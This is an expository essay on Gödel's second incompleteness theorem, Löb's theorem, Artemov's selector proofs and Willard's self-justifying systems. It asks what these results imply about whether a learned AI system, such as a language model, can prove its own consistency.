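# Consistency proofs and learned AI systems

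## What a consistency proof is and what Gödel's second theorem forbids

A consistency proof is a mathematical argument that a given set of axioms never leads to a contradiction. In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert made such proofs the goal of a research programme. He proposed treating the proofs of a powerful theory as finite strings of symbols and showing, by elementary reasoning about strings, that none of them ends in a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two incompleteness theorems that blocked the programme in its original form. He proved in the second that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove the standard sentence expressing its own consistency.

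Writers on artificial intelligence now often cite this theorem, usually to settle whether an AI system could show that its own reasoning is reliable, and they draw opposite conclusions from it. Part of the difficulty is that a neural network is not a set of axioms, so it is unclear what the theorem would apply to. The logic needs to be explained first because the disagreement depends on which of the theorem's hypotheses a given system meets.

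### Theories, proofs and the sentence Con(T)

A formal theory consists of axioms in a precise language together with everything that follows from them by fixed rules of logic. A proof in the theory is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A program must be able to recognise the axioms and the legitimate steps, so it can check any finished proof, however hard the proof was to find. A program can also list every theorem by running through all finite strings of symbols, keeping the ones that are proofs, and printing their last lines. Logicians call a set computably enumerable if a program can list its members.

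The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has a few axioms for addition, multiplication and "the next number", plus the principle of induction, which gives PA the axiom φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x+1)) → ∀xφ(x) for every formula φ(x) of the language. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a program can easily check whether a given sentence is one of them. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is much stronger and suffices for nearly all ordinary mathematics.

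A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets out two other definitions that are equivalent in classical logic. One is that the theory does not prove ⊥, a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1, and the other is that there is at least one sentence the theory does not prove. The definitions are equivalent because a theory that proves a contradiction proves every sentence in its language.

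Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. A sound theory proves only true sentences, which in arithmetic means sentences true of the natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent theory need not be sound, and the neatest example uses the sentence that Gödel's second theorem is about.

To build that sentence, Gödel gave a code number to every sentence and to every finite list of sentences. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation with numbers, which the language of arithmetic can describe. There is a formula Prf(y, x) that holds exactly when y codes a proof in the theory T of the sentence with code x. The formula "there is a y such that Prf(y, x)" then expresses that T proves the sentence with code x, and □A abbreviates this formula applied to the code of a sentence A. The sentence Con(T) is ¬□⊥, which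 means that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in T. It is a statement about numbers, with the same logical form as the claim that a certain equation has no whole-number solution.

A consistent theory can prove false statements, including ones about its own consistency. Suppose PA is consistent, and add to it the axiom ¬Con(PA), "PA is inconsistent". The new axiom is false, but the enlarged theory is still consistent, because deriving a contradiction from the axiom would amount to proving Con(PA) in PA, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The enlarged theory proves that some number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1, and it also proves of each particular number that it does not code one. No contradiction follows, because a finite proof can use only finitely many of these denials. The enlarged theory also proves its own inconsistency, since every proof in PA is also a proof in the enlarged theory.

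### The hypotheses of the theorem

Gödel's second theorem is that T does not prove Con(T) if four conditions hold, each of which matters: a program can list T's axioms, T contains enough arithmetic, T is consistent, and the formula □ meets three requirements known as the derivability conditions.

The theorem requires that a program can list the theory's axioms. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic includes PA, is consistent, and decides every arithmetical sentence, but the theorem does not apply to it because no program can list it. Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth shows that no formula of arithmetic defines this set, so there is no arithmetical sentence Con for it to prove or fail to prove. The program that lists a theory's axioms need not be able to tell whether a given sentence is an axiom. Replacing the *n*-th axiom on the list with *n* copies of itself joined with "and" always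 gives an equivalent set of axioms that a program can recognise.

"Enough arithmetic" also has a definite meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, seven basic axioms without induction suffice for the first theorem, which provides a sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute. The standard proofs of the second theorem need roughly Primitive Recursive Arithmetic, a system between those seven axioms and PA that allows induction only for simple formulas. The theory of addition without multiplication has too little arithmetic. It is complete, and a program can decide every question in it. A theory that is not about numbers still has enough arithmetic if arithmetic can be translated into it, which is why the theorem applies to ZFC.

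The derivability conditions concern the formula □. For all sentences A and B:

- **(D1)** If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **(D2)** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **(D3)** T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because a proof of A is a finite object with a code number, checking that number is a finite calculation, and T can reproduce any finite calculation. D2 holds because a proof of A → B, followed by a proof of A and then the line B, is a proof of B. Salehi (2017) observes in *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness* that T needs to prove only that any two strings can be joined. D3 takes the most work because the argument for D1 must be carried out within T. For PA, this requires about a dozen pages of tedious coding that few textbooks print.

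The conditions on □ are needed because the theorem depends on which formula is used to express provability. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a variant that counts A as provable only if some number codes a proof of A and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬A. If T is consistent, Rosser's formula picks out exactly the same sentences as □, yet T can prove its own "consistency" when Rosser's formula is used to express it. The conditions don't fully determine what provability means, either, since the formula "x is the code of a sentence" trivially satisfies all of them. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes further and argues that Con(T) is not what genuine consistency requires.

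Logicians have since worked out which assumptions the theorem needs. Robert Jeroslow showed in 1973 that Gödel's theorem can do without D2, though Löb's theorem, discussed next, still uses all three conditions. In *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, Popescu and Traytel (2021) proved the theorems for a partially specified logic, used software to check the steps, and compared Jeroslow's variation with other approaches. The hypotheses are very well understood, which is useful when someone proposes to apply them to a neural network.

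### Löb's theorem, and Gödel's theorem from it

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a theory can prove a sentence that expresses its own provability. Martin Löb answered three years later with a more general result, that T can prove □S → S ("if T proves S, then S") only for sentences S that T already proves.

The proof also needs the diagonal lemma. By this lemma, for any formula F(x) there is a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ F(the code of D). Applying it to the formula "if T proves x, then S" gives a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → S). Suppose T proves □S → S. Then T proves each of the following lines.

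1. L ↔ (□L → S), by the diagonal lemma.
2. L → (□L → S), from line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → S)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □L → □(□L → S), from line 3 by D2.
5. □L → (□□L → □S), from line 4 by D2 again.
6. □L → □□L, by D3.
7. □L → □S, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □S → S, by the supposition.
9. □L → S, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, from lines 1 and 9, since line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1.
11. □L, from line 10 by D1.
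12. S, from lines 9 and 11.

Line 12 can seem like a cheat. The argument copies an old paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If we assume that the sentence is true, then the conditional it expresses holds, so Santa Claus exists. This proves the conditional, which is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. The reasoning leads to this false conclusion when it is about truth, but it is valid when provability replaces truth, because the step from a statement being provable to its being so is no longer automatic and line 8 has to supply it.

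Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when S is the absurdity ⊥. Con(T) is ¬□⊥, which in classical logic is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If T proves this, then by Löb's theorem T also proves ⊥. A consistent T therefore never proves Con(T).

T can also formalise this whole argument. Salehi shows that T proves the sentence "if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T)". PA, for example, proves this conditional for itself but does not prove the "if" part, Con(PA).

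Löb's theorem is also more general than Gödel's. The natural way to express within T that its proofs can be trusted is a reflection principle, the general principle that whatever T proves is true. In the language of arithmetic, this principle has to be stated as infinitely many sentences □A → A, one for each A, because no single formula can express arithmetical truth. By Löb's theorem, T proves □A → A exactly when it proves A. For example, if C is an open conjecture about numbers, PA proves "if PA proves C, then C" only if it proves C itself, in which case the implication isn't needed to establish C.

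### What a self-proof would have been worth

Even if Gödel had been wrong and PA did prove Con(PA), the proof would give someone who doubted PA no reason to trust it. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so any inconsistent theory T that can express its own consistency also proves Con(T). Gödel's theorem implies something stronger: if a theory meets the theorem's hypotheses other than consistency and proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent.

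The theorem ended Hilbert's hope of using a weak theory that nobody doubts to prove the consistency of a stronger theory that contains it. If ZFC cannot prove Con(ZFC), then PA cannot either, because ZFC proves everything that PA proves.

A stronger theory can still prove the consistency of a weaker one. ZFC proves Con(PA), for example. But such a proof is only as reliable as the stronger theory, and a theory that extends T inherits any contradiction in T. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including Con(T), so the proof gives a sceptic about T no reason to believe that T is consistent. One can also add Con(T) to T as a new axiom. The resulting theory is stronger but, if consistent, does not prove its own consistency, and the same is true each time the step is repeated.

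Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof is the most interesting case because it does more than assume a theory larger than PA. It uses the ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1 and, much later, ω², ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. The first ordinal beyond all these towers is ε₀. Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to each proof in PA and gave a procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction into another proof of a contradiction with a smaller ordinal. If PA were inconsistent, repeating this procedure would produce an endless descent through the ordinals, which the principle of transfinite induction up to ε₀ rules out. The rest of the argument is elementary, so this principle is the only part that PA cannot prove.

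Gentzen's proof is weaker than PA in one respect, because it leaves out induction for complicated formulas, and stronger in another, because it uses a longer induction, up to ε₀, for simple ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that limited cases of transfinite induction are acceptable even to constructivists, who distrust much of set theory. A reader who finds the descent argument more evident than PA's axioms therefore gains a reason to believe PA is consistent. But that reason depends on trusting induction up to ε₀, which a sceptic can also question.

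Gödel's second theorem limits what can be derived within a particular theory, so it leaves open whether people can know that PA is consistent through an argument from outside PA. Most mathematicians think they have a convincing one: the axioms of PA are true of the numbers, the rules of logic preserve truth, and so no contradiction can be derived. People can formulate this argument, but it cannot be formulated in PA because arithmetical truth cannot be defined there. Whether people are entitled to the premise that the axioms are true is a further question that no formal proof will settle.

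### What a learned system is

A learned system is a program whose behaviour depends on parameters fitted to data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. In a large language model, the parameters are a very long list of numbers. The network takes the text so far and returns a probability for each word that might come next (Wolfram 2023). The surrounding program picks a word, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The same question can therefore get different answers when asked twice, and a change in the preceding text can change the answer even with the randomness switched off. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats such models more abstractly, as computable functions from input strings to distributions over outputs.

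A learned system does not look much like a theory. Nobody can say which of its parameters are the axioms, and its outputs do not obey rules of logic, since a model may output A, then "A implies B", and then the negation of B. A theory that proves both A and ¬A proves everything, but a model that outputs both does not then start to output 0 = 1. A model can also retract an earlier output, whereas a fixed theory never retracts a theorem. Still, once the parameters, the arithmetic and the source of randomness are fixed, each run is a definite computation, which we can describe mathematically as exactly as we can describe a proof.

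### Three things that could be consistent

People who ask whether an AI system can prove its own consistency may have any of three objects in mind, and Gödel's second theorem applies very differently to each.

If a model writes formal proofs in PA, Gödel's second theorem applies to PA. The model will not find a PA-proof of Con(PA) unless PA is inconsistent. This is a limit on PA, so it applies equally to a human writing proofs in PA. Either can switch to ZFC and prove Con(PA) there.

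Another is the set of sentences that the system asserts. Checking this set for consistency first requires a rule for which outputs count, such as whether a sentence belongs if the model produces it once or only if it does so most of the time. Anyone claiming consistency must also say whether they mean the assertions alone or their deductive closure, which is the assertions plus everything that follows from them. The difference matters because the sentences A, A → B and ¬B don't include any sentence together with its negation, but a contradiction follows from them. The closure at least has the form of a theory, but it is less clear whether it meets the theorem's other hypotheses, including consistency.

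The remaining object is the program itself, for which a consistency claim might read "for every prompt of at most a thousand characters, this program never answers yes both to a sentence and to its negation". With the randomness fixed, that claim covers finitely many runs, so if it is true, PA proves it by going through every run. The obstacle is size, not incompleteness. This method does not work in general for claims about unlimited inputs or unlimited running time. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) recalls Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. This limit applies even to programs that contain no axioms.

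### "A language model is not a theory"

People conflated these objects before language models existed. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that minds cannot be machines, because for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic there is a sentence that the machine cannot produce as true but that people can see is true. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended similar claims. The usual reply, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, is that people can see that the sentence is true only if they can see that the machine is consistent, and for a complicated machine they generally cannot. Turing had already pointed out a different assumption in 1947, in a remark quoted in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019). He held that the theorems imply nothing about the intelligence of a machine that "makes no pretence at infallibility".

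Recent writing also extends Gödel's second theorem to language models, with less argument. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of false statements by language models, calls the models "complex formal systems" and infers from the theorem that they cannot prove the consistency of their own text generation. The survey identifies no axioms, notion of proof or provability formula, so the theorem cannot be applied. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) is more careful. It offers Gödel's results as a historical analogy and denies that its own results follow from them.

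A common objection to the survey's inference is that Gödel's theorem does not directly apply to LLMs. The research note *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* makes this objection, stating that "An LLM is not a first-order theory" and that its consistency has no formal definition. In a teaching chapter on the same website, *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, Grigoryan (2026) instead counts any precisely described AI as a formal system that inherits the limitation. That seems too broad, because a thermostat also has a precise description, but the question of whether it can prove Con(PA) does not arise.

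The reply is right about the network, taken as a list of parameters. But Gödel's theorem still applies to the theory in which a model writes its proofs, and the reply does not address what happens once somebody fixes a rule for reading off the model's assertions and closes them under logic. The theorem can also limit what is provable about a program. If a program lists the theorems of PA one after another, the claim that it never prints 0 = 1 is a restatement of Con(PA), so PA cannot prove it. Even where the theorem does not apply, a system may still be inconsistent, or consistent for reasons that nobody can establish. The reply therefore has to be tested separately for the proof theory, the assertions and the program, and a favourable answer for one does not carry over to the others.

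## What a formal theory can still prove about its own consistency

Gödel's second theorem rules out a PA-proof of one sentence, Con(PA). Two logicians have looked for something close to that sentence that a theory can prove about itself. Sergei Artemov, of the City University of New York, keeps PA unchanged but changes what counts as a proof of its consistency. Dan Willard, of the State University of New York at Albany, kept a single sentence asserting consistency but weakened the arithmetic and the rules of proof. Both thought their results mattered for machines that reason.

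### Consistency as a series of statements

Con(PA) is the single sentence ∀x C(x), where C(x) is the formula "x does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1". In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) instead reads consistency as the infinite series C(0), C(1), C(2), ..., one statement for each possible derivation. He traces this reading to Hilbert, who wanted an operation that turns any derivation into a form that plainly contains no contradiction, and a proof that the operation always succeeds.

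If PA is consistent, it proves every sentence in the series, because each one reports the result of a finite calculation. Artemov agrees that this is too cheap to count as a consistency proof, so he asks for two further things. A selector is a computable function s that takes a number n and returns a PA-proof of C(n). A verifier is one ordinary PA-proof that the selector never fails:

PA ⊢ ∀x Prf(s(x), C(x))

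Here ⊢ means "proves", and C(x) inside Prf stands for the code of the sentence about the number x. Artemov calls the pair a selector proof. He points out that mathematicians argue this way all the time. For example, to show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they give a formula for the coefficients of the product, and for each pair of polynomials PA can prove the resulting equation.

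The easiest example of a selector proof of consistency comes from a question that M. Vardi put to Artemov in 2021. Let PA^ω be the theory obtained from PA by adding Con(PA), then the consistency sentence of the resulting theory, and so on through all the finite stages. Any derivation in PA^ω uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some stage n. The consistency sentence for stage n is an axiom of PA^ω, so PA^ω proves that this derivation does not end in a contradiction. Finding n is a simple computation, and PA can verify that the method always works. Gödel's theorem still applies, so PA^ω does not prove Con(PA^ω).

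### The selector for PA

PA has no such consistency axioms, so Artemov uses partial truth definitions. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for each n, a formula Trₙ defines truth for sentences with at most n alternating blocks of "for all" and "there is". For every such sentence A, PA proves Trₙ(A) ↔ A. In particular, PA proves ¬Trₙ(0 = 1).

Given a derivation D, the selector builds a PA-proof as follows.

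1. Join all the lines of D with "and" into one sentence D*, and compute an n large enough for Trₙ to cover it.
2. Write out a PA-proof of D* → Trₙ(D*).
3. Write out a PA-proof of D*, which is easy because D already proves each of its own lines.
4. Combine these into a proof of Trₙ(D*).
5. Write out a PA-proof of ¬Trₙ(0 = 1).
6. Conclude that 0 = 1 is not among the lines of D.

This is the familiar argument that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, restricted to one derivation at a time. Every step of the procedure is a mechanical operation on strings, so PA can prove that the procedure always returns a correct proof of the right sentence.

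### Why Con(PA) does not follow

The verifier establishes that, for every x, PA proves C(x). Deriving Con(PA) from this would mean inferring C(x) from "PA proves C(x)", which requires a reflection principle that, by Löb's theorem, PA does not have in general. Richard Kimberly Heck, a philosopher at Brown University, found the same gap in the construction itself, where different derivations need different truth formulas but PA has no formula Trₙ in which n is a variable.

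In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) found the exact condition under which PA can go from proofs of each instance C(x) to a proof that C(x) holds for every x. For each finite set of its own axioms, PA proves a reflection principle, which states that whatever the set proves is true. Suppose that the proofs s(0), s(1), s(2), ... all used axioms from one finite set W, and that PA could verify this. Then PA could prove that, for every x, W proves C(x), and conclude by reflection that C(x) holds for every x. A selector proof of this kind is called compact, and a compact selector proof of PA's consistency would give a PA-proof of Con(PA).

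Artemov's selector is not compact. Derivations with more complicated formulas need a larger n, and the proofs about Trₙ then need more instances of the induction axiom, so no finite set of these instances is enough for all the proofs. In *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025), Artemov concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only compact consistency proofs. He offers this as the answer to the logician Lev Beklemishev's question about which consistency proofs the theorem excludes.

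Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed independently in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). This follows from a general result that Gadsby credits to Ignjatović: PA has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when PA proves Con(PA) → Con(W). If W is PA + Con(PA), a proof of that conditional in PA would let us prove W's consistency in W, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. If W is PA itself, the conditional is the tautology Con(PA) → Con(PA), so we learn nothing about PA in particular from the mere existence of a selector proof.

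### What a user of the system would learn

In a more recent survey, *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov says selector proofs remove a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI, and undercut the Lucas–Penrose argument that minds surpass machines. On this view, making AI safe and reliable is a matter of engineering, alignment and formal verification.

Suppose that a program writes proofs in PA and its user worries that it will one day prove 0 = 1. The user can check any finished derivation for 0 = 1 by reading it. The selector returns a second, longer derivation whose last line is the statement that the first does not contain 0 = 1. But the second derivation is also in PA, so a user who doubts PA has no special reason to believe that statement. The user's real worry is about derivations that nobody has written yet. The verifier covers those too, but it establishes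 only that PA proves, for each one, that it does not contain 0 = 1.

An inconsistent theory can pass the same test. Artemov extends his recipe to any theory T in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, and none of the steps requires T to be consistent. Let T be PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1, and take the one-line derivation "0 = 1". T proves that line, so it also proves that the line is true in the sense of Trₙ. But T proves ¬Trₙ(0 = 1) as well, so it proves that 0 = 1 does not occur in the derivation. That sentence is false, yet the selector has returned a correct T-proof of it, and the verifier is still valid. A user therefore can't tell from a theory's selector and verifier alone whether the theory is consistent.

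Artemov answers that showing consistency "within T" has two parts. The first is an ordinary mathematical argument that T is consistent, which fails if T is inconsistent. The second is a formalisation of that argument in T, which shows only that the argument used no assumptions from outside T. For PA + (0 = 1), the ordinary argument fails because the axiom 0 = 1 is false. Artemov had insisted in an earlier exchange that the ordinary argument has to come first.

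This defence is coherent, but all of its assurance comes from the ordinary argument, which persuades only people who already accept PA's axioms. Artemov (2024) grants that the value of such a proof depends on how much one already trusts T, and *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) makes a similar point about consistency proofs in general.

Selector proofs still offer a modest gain. Someone who accepts PA can certify derivations one at a time without adding Con(PA), then the consistency of the enlarged theory, and so on without end. But users of AI systems usually want evidence for someone who doesn't yet trust the theory, or a guarantee about all future proofs at once. Selector proofs provide neither, so the claim about self-verifying AI is too strong.

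### The dispute over what expresses consistency

Artemov first circulated the idea in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), and logicians argued about it that spring on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, objected that Artemov had replaced Con(PA) with a weaker schema and that logicians had long known results of this kind. For example, for any finite set of the axioms of ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice), ZF proves that the set has a model. Chow saw no new philosophical insight. When Artemov replied that he had applied the known tools differently, Chow answered that it was all standard.

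Chow also objected to a principle Artemov had stated on the list, that a schema is provable by elementary means if each of its instances is. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and each instance can be checked by a short calculation. Chow pointed out that under Artemov's principle, a proof of the conjecture by any method would make it provable by elementary means.

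Requiring a verifier answers this objection. The result about conditionals above holds for any property that a finite calculation can check, so Goldbach's conjecture has a selector proof in PA only if PA proves that Con(PA) implies the conjecture. A proof of the conjecture from much stronger axioms need not yield that proof in PA. The requirement is therefore a real restriction for Goldbach's conjecture, but it is trivial for PA's own consistency, because Con(PA) implies itself.

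Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, compared Artemov's proposal with consistency as defined by Rosser's formula, which disregards a proof if a proof of the negation comes first. The very weak theory Q can prove the Rosser consistency of many inconsistent theories, because the first proof of 0 ≠ 1 only has to come before the first proof of 0 = 1.

Heck then considered the statement "for every n, T proves that n is not a proof of 0 = 1" and showed that a modest fragment of PA proves it for every T that contains Q, consistent or not. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that n is not a proof of 0 = 1. If T is consistent, n is not a proof of 0 = 1, and T can prove this by calculation. Artemov replied that he had discussed that statement only to reject it, and that his own proposal was different. Heck answered that Artemov's proof is an informal proof of the same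 statement.

Heck's two cases also give a selector, which Artemov describes in the 2024 paper. Given x, the selector checks whether x is a proof of 0 = 1. If it isn't, the selector returns the calculation that shows this. If it is, the selector returns x followed by a derivation of C(x) from the contradiction. PA verifies this trivial selector as readily as the elaborate one, so it meets the formal definition. Artemov denies that it proves consistency, because in the second case it returns what he calls a fake proof.

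That denial rests on an informal judgment, and Artemov replies that his opponents need one too. PA proves its own Rosser consistency but not Con(PA), so anyone who concludes that PA cannot prove its own consistency has already judged that Con(PA) expresses consistency and that Rosser's sentence does not. He is right about this, but defenders of the usual reading can point to the derivability conditions, which Rosser's formula does not satisfy, even if those conditions don't settle everything. The definition of a selector proof contains no comparable condition that separates the elaborate selector from the trivial one.

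Artemov also argues that Con(PA) is too strong to express consistency. Some models of PA contain extra elements beyond the ordinary numbers, and the ∀x in Con(PA) ranges over them too. In some of these models Con(PA) is false because an extra element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", although it corresponds to no finite derivation. Each formula in the series C(0), C(1), C(2), ... is about an ordinary number and holds in every model of PA. Adding the series to PA as axioms therefore lets PA prove nothing new, whereas adding Con(PA) gives a stronger theory.

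All of this mathematics is correct. But when Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, writes "every sentence in the series is true" as one arithmetical sentence, PA proves that this sentence is equivalent to Con(PA). The difference in strength therefore disappears once someone asserts inside PA that the whole series holds.

Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, tries to supply the missing distinction between the two selectors. Given a derivation d in a theory T, his selector extracts the finite set of axioms that d uses, writes out a T-proof that this set is consistent, and concludes that d is not a proof of 0 = 1. The method works for any T that is uniformly reflexive, meaning that one simple computable function returns a T-proof of consistency for every finite set of T's axioms.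 PA and ZF both qualify, as do many of their extensions, so the method also applies beyond arithmetic.

Grobner's condition distinguishes the two methods, because the trivial selector does not check which axioms a derivation uses. But it does not distinguish consistent theories from inconsistent ones, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the consistency of each of its finite parts. Grobner places selector proofs between checking instances one by one and proving Con(T), and he says that they give no general way to infer truth from provability.

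### Willard's self-justifying systems

Willard instead looked for theories that contain a single sentence asserting their own consistency. Willard (2013), in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, calls a set of axioms with a method of deduction self-justifying if one of its theorems states that the method produces no contradiction from those axioms, and if the axioms are in fact consistent. To meet the first condition, one can simply add to any theory the axiom "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this sentence". But if the original theory is as strong as PA, the enlarged theory is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. Willard's problem was to find theories weak enough to remain consistent when this axiom is added.

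These theories mostly give up assumptions that let numbers grow quickly. Ordinary arithmetic assumes that every number has a successor and that any two numbers have a sum and a product. A theory can express facts about multiplication without assuming that products always exist. Willard defines the relation "x times y is z" using division, and his systems can prove, for example, that the order of the factors makes no difference. They lack the axiom that such a z exists for every x and y, which would make multiplication a total function. Squaring 2 a hundred times gives 2^(2^100), whereas reaching it by repeated doubling takes about 2^100 steps. Without the missing axiom, a theory of this kind has no short proof that so large a number exists.

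What a theory can prove about its own consistency also depends on the method of deduction. Hilbert-style deduction includes modus ponens, the rule that B follows from A and A → B, which lets a proof reuse earlier results. The method of semantic tableaux lacks this rule. A tableau proof assumes the negation of the sentence to be proved and breaks it into parts until every branch contains a contradiction. The two methods yield the same theorems, but tableau proofs can be enormously longer, and a weak theory may be unable to prove that the methods agree. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) notes that tableau consistency and related notions behave differently over different base theories.

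Willard summarises the known results according to which assumptions a theory makes.

| What the theory assumes always exists | Deduction | Can it affirm its own consistency? |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Hilbert-style | Yes, in some systems |
| Successors | Hilbert-style | No, in any natural system |
| Successors and sums | Tableaux | Yes, in some systems |
| Successors, sums and products | Tableaux | No, in most systems |

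The negative result for Hilbert-style deduction comes mainly from Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay, and it holds without the induction principle. Willard later found systems that allow a multiplication function, but they use a different form of deduction, which can be exponentially less efficient than tableaux.

Willard's main construction begins with a chosen theory A, such as PA in a suitable language. The new system has axioms for addition and doubling, plus a finite set of axioms that proves every true statement whose quantifiers are all bounded. It also has an axiom "if A proves Φ, then Φ" for each sentence Φ stating that all numbers have some property that a bounded search can check. The last axiom states that no such Φ and its negation are both provable from the full set of axioms, including this one. The system therefore proves every theorem of A that has the same form as Φ, and asserts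 its own consistency for sentences of that form. Willard could allow modus ponens for lemmas with one block of unbounded quantifiers, but if the rule extends to lemmas with two alternating blocks, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies again.

Willard proved that the system is consistent if all of A's axioms are true of the natural numbers. He describes this proof as the hardest part of the work, and it is the only part that gives anyone a reason to believe the system's statement that it is consistent. That statement is an axiom of the system, and an inconsistent theory can have the same kind of axiom, so a user who sees a program print it has no evidence that it is true.

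In *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, Willard (2018) nevertheless argued that such systems have practical value. He wrote that engineering problems do not require short proofs that gigantic numbers exist, and that a reasoner, human or computer, needs at least a partial grasp of its own consistency to explain why its thinking is worth studying. The first claim is plausible, but the second is harder to accept, because mathematicians rely on PA without a PA-proof of Con(PA), and an axiom of self-consistency would not protect them if PA's other axioms were wrong.

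Both approaches start from a theory that somebody has already written down. Artemov's selector takes the code of a derivation as input, and a derivation exists only relative to a list of axioms and rules. Willard's last axiom refers to the system's other axioms through a formula that describes them. A trained network comes with no such list, so neither result applies to a learned system's own assertions until somebody supplies one.

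## Treating a learned system's assertions as a theory

The research note *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* objects that a language model is not a theory. One can answer this objection by building a formal theory from the model's answers. With the network's parameters and a rule for interpreting its answers both fixed, the theory consists of the sentences the network asserts and everything that follows logically from them. It is harder to say what Gödel's theorem then implies about the network, since the network never produced most of the sentences in that theory.

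### From answers to axioms

The construction first fixes everything that affects an answer, including the parameters, the numerical precision and the text that precedes the question. The network is then asked to label each sentence of arithmetic True or False, in a fresh session each time. A reading rule decides which answers count as assertions. The simplest rule is greedy output, which takes the most probable answer. Another samples 101 answers, using a fixed list of random numbers, and requires at least 51 to be True. A stricter rule requires the probability of True to reach a threshold such as 0.95.

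*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) contains a formula that could be used for the threshold rule. After a model answers a question, a second prompt asks it whether the answer is correct. Let p_T be the total probability the model gives to common variants of "True" as the next token, and p_F the total for "False". The score is p_T/(p_T + p_F), which leaves out the probability of every other token. If the model gives 0.019 to "True", 0.001 to "False" and 0.98 to other tokens, the score is still 0.95.

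These rules can give different assertion sets for the same network. If the network answers True to a sentence with probability 0.6 and False otherwise, greedy output accepts the sentence, the majority rule very probably does too, and the 0.95 threshold rejects it. The research note is right insofar as a network has no definite assertion set until somebody chooses a rule.

Given a rule for what counts as an assertion, a program can go through the sentences of arithmetic in order of length, give each one to the network, and list the ones the rule accepts. Each check takes a finite time, so the program can also decide whether any given sentence is on the list. This is no longer true under a more generous rule that counts a sentence as asserted if some prompt, of any length, leads the system to output it. A program can try the prompts one by one, but if a sentence hasn't appeared after a million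 prompts, the program can't tell whether it will appear later.

A trick due to the logician William Craig turns even this kind of list into axioms that a program can recognise. It replaces the *n*-th sentence with *n* copies of itself joined by "and", so the third sentence A₃ becomes A₃ ∧ A₃ ∧ A₃. To test whether a sentence of 40 symbols is one of the new axioms, the program runs the list until it has printed 40 items, with repetitions allowed so that the list never runs out. Any axiom made from a later item has more than 40 symbols, so the program only needs to compare the sentence with the first 40 new axioms.

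Let T be the deductive closure of these axioms. T is a formal theory, and by construction a program can list its theorems. Gödel's second theorem also requires that T be consistent and contain enough arithmetic. In the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, "enough" means the seven axioms of the theory Q, plus whatever T needs to prove "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G", where G is a sentence that T proves equivalent to its own unprovability in T.

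T contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's second theorem if the network answers True to each axiom on a certain finite list. The list axiomatizes the fragment of PA that restricts induction to formulas with a single unbounded "there is". If the network does answer True to each, whether the theorem applies depends only on whether T is consistent.

### What the construction costs

Consistency is a strict requirement. If the network accepts A, A → B and ¬B for even one pair of sentences, T contains every sentence of arithmetic, including both Con(T) and its negation. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to consistent theories. Researchers who test language models for contradictions regularly find them, so T is probably inconsistent for most existing models under most reading rules.

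No program can, in general, repair the list by going down it and dropping any sentence that contradicts the ones already kept, because no algorithm decides whether a finite set of arithmetical sentences is consistent. The repaired list might therefore be one that no program can print, and then another of the theorem's hypotheses would fail.

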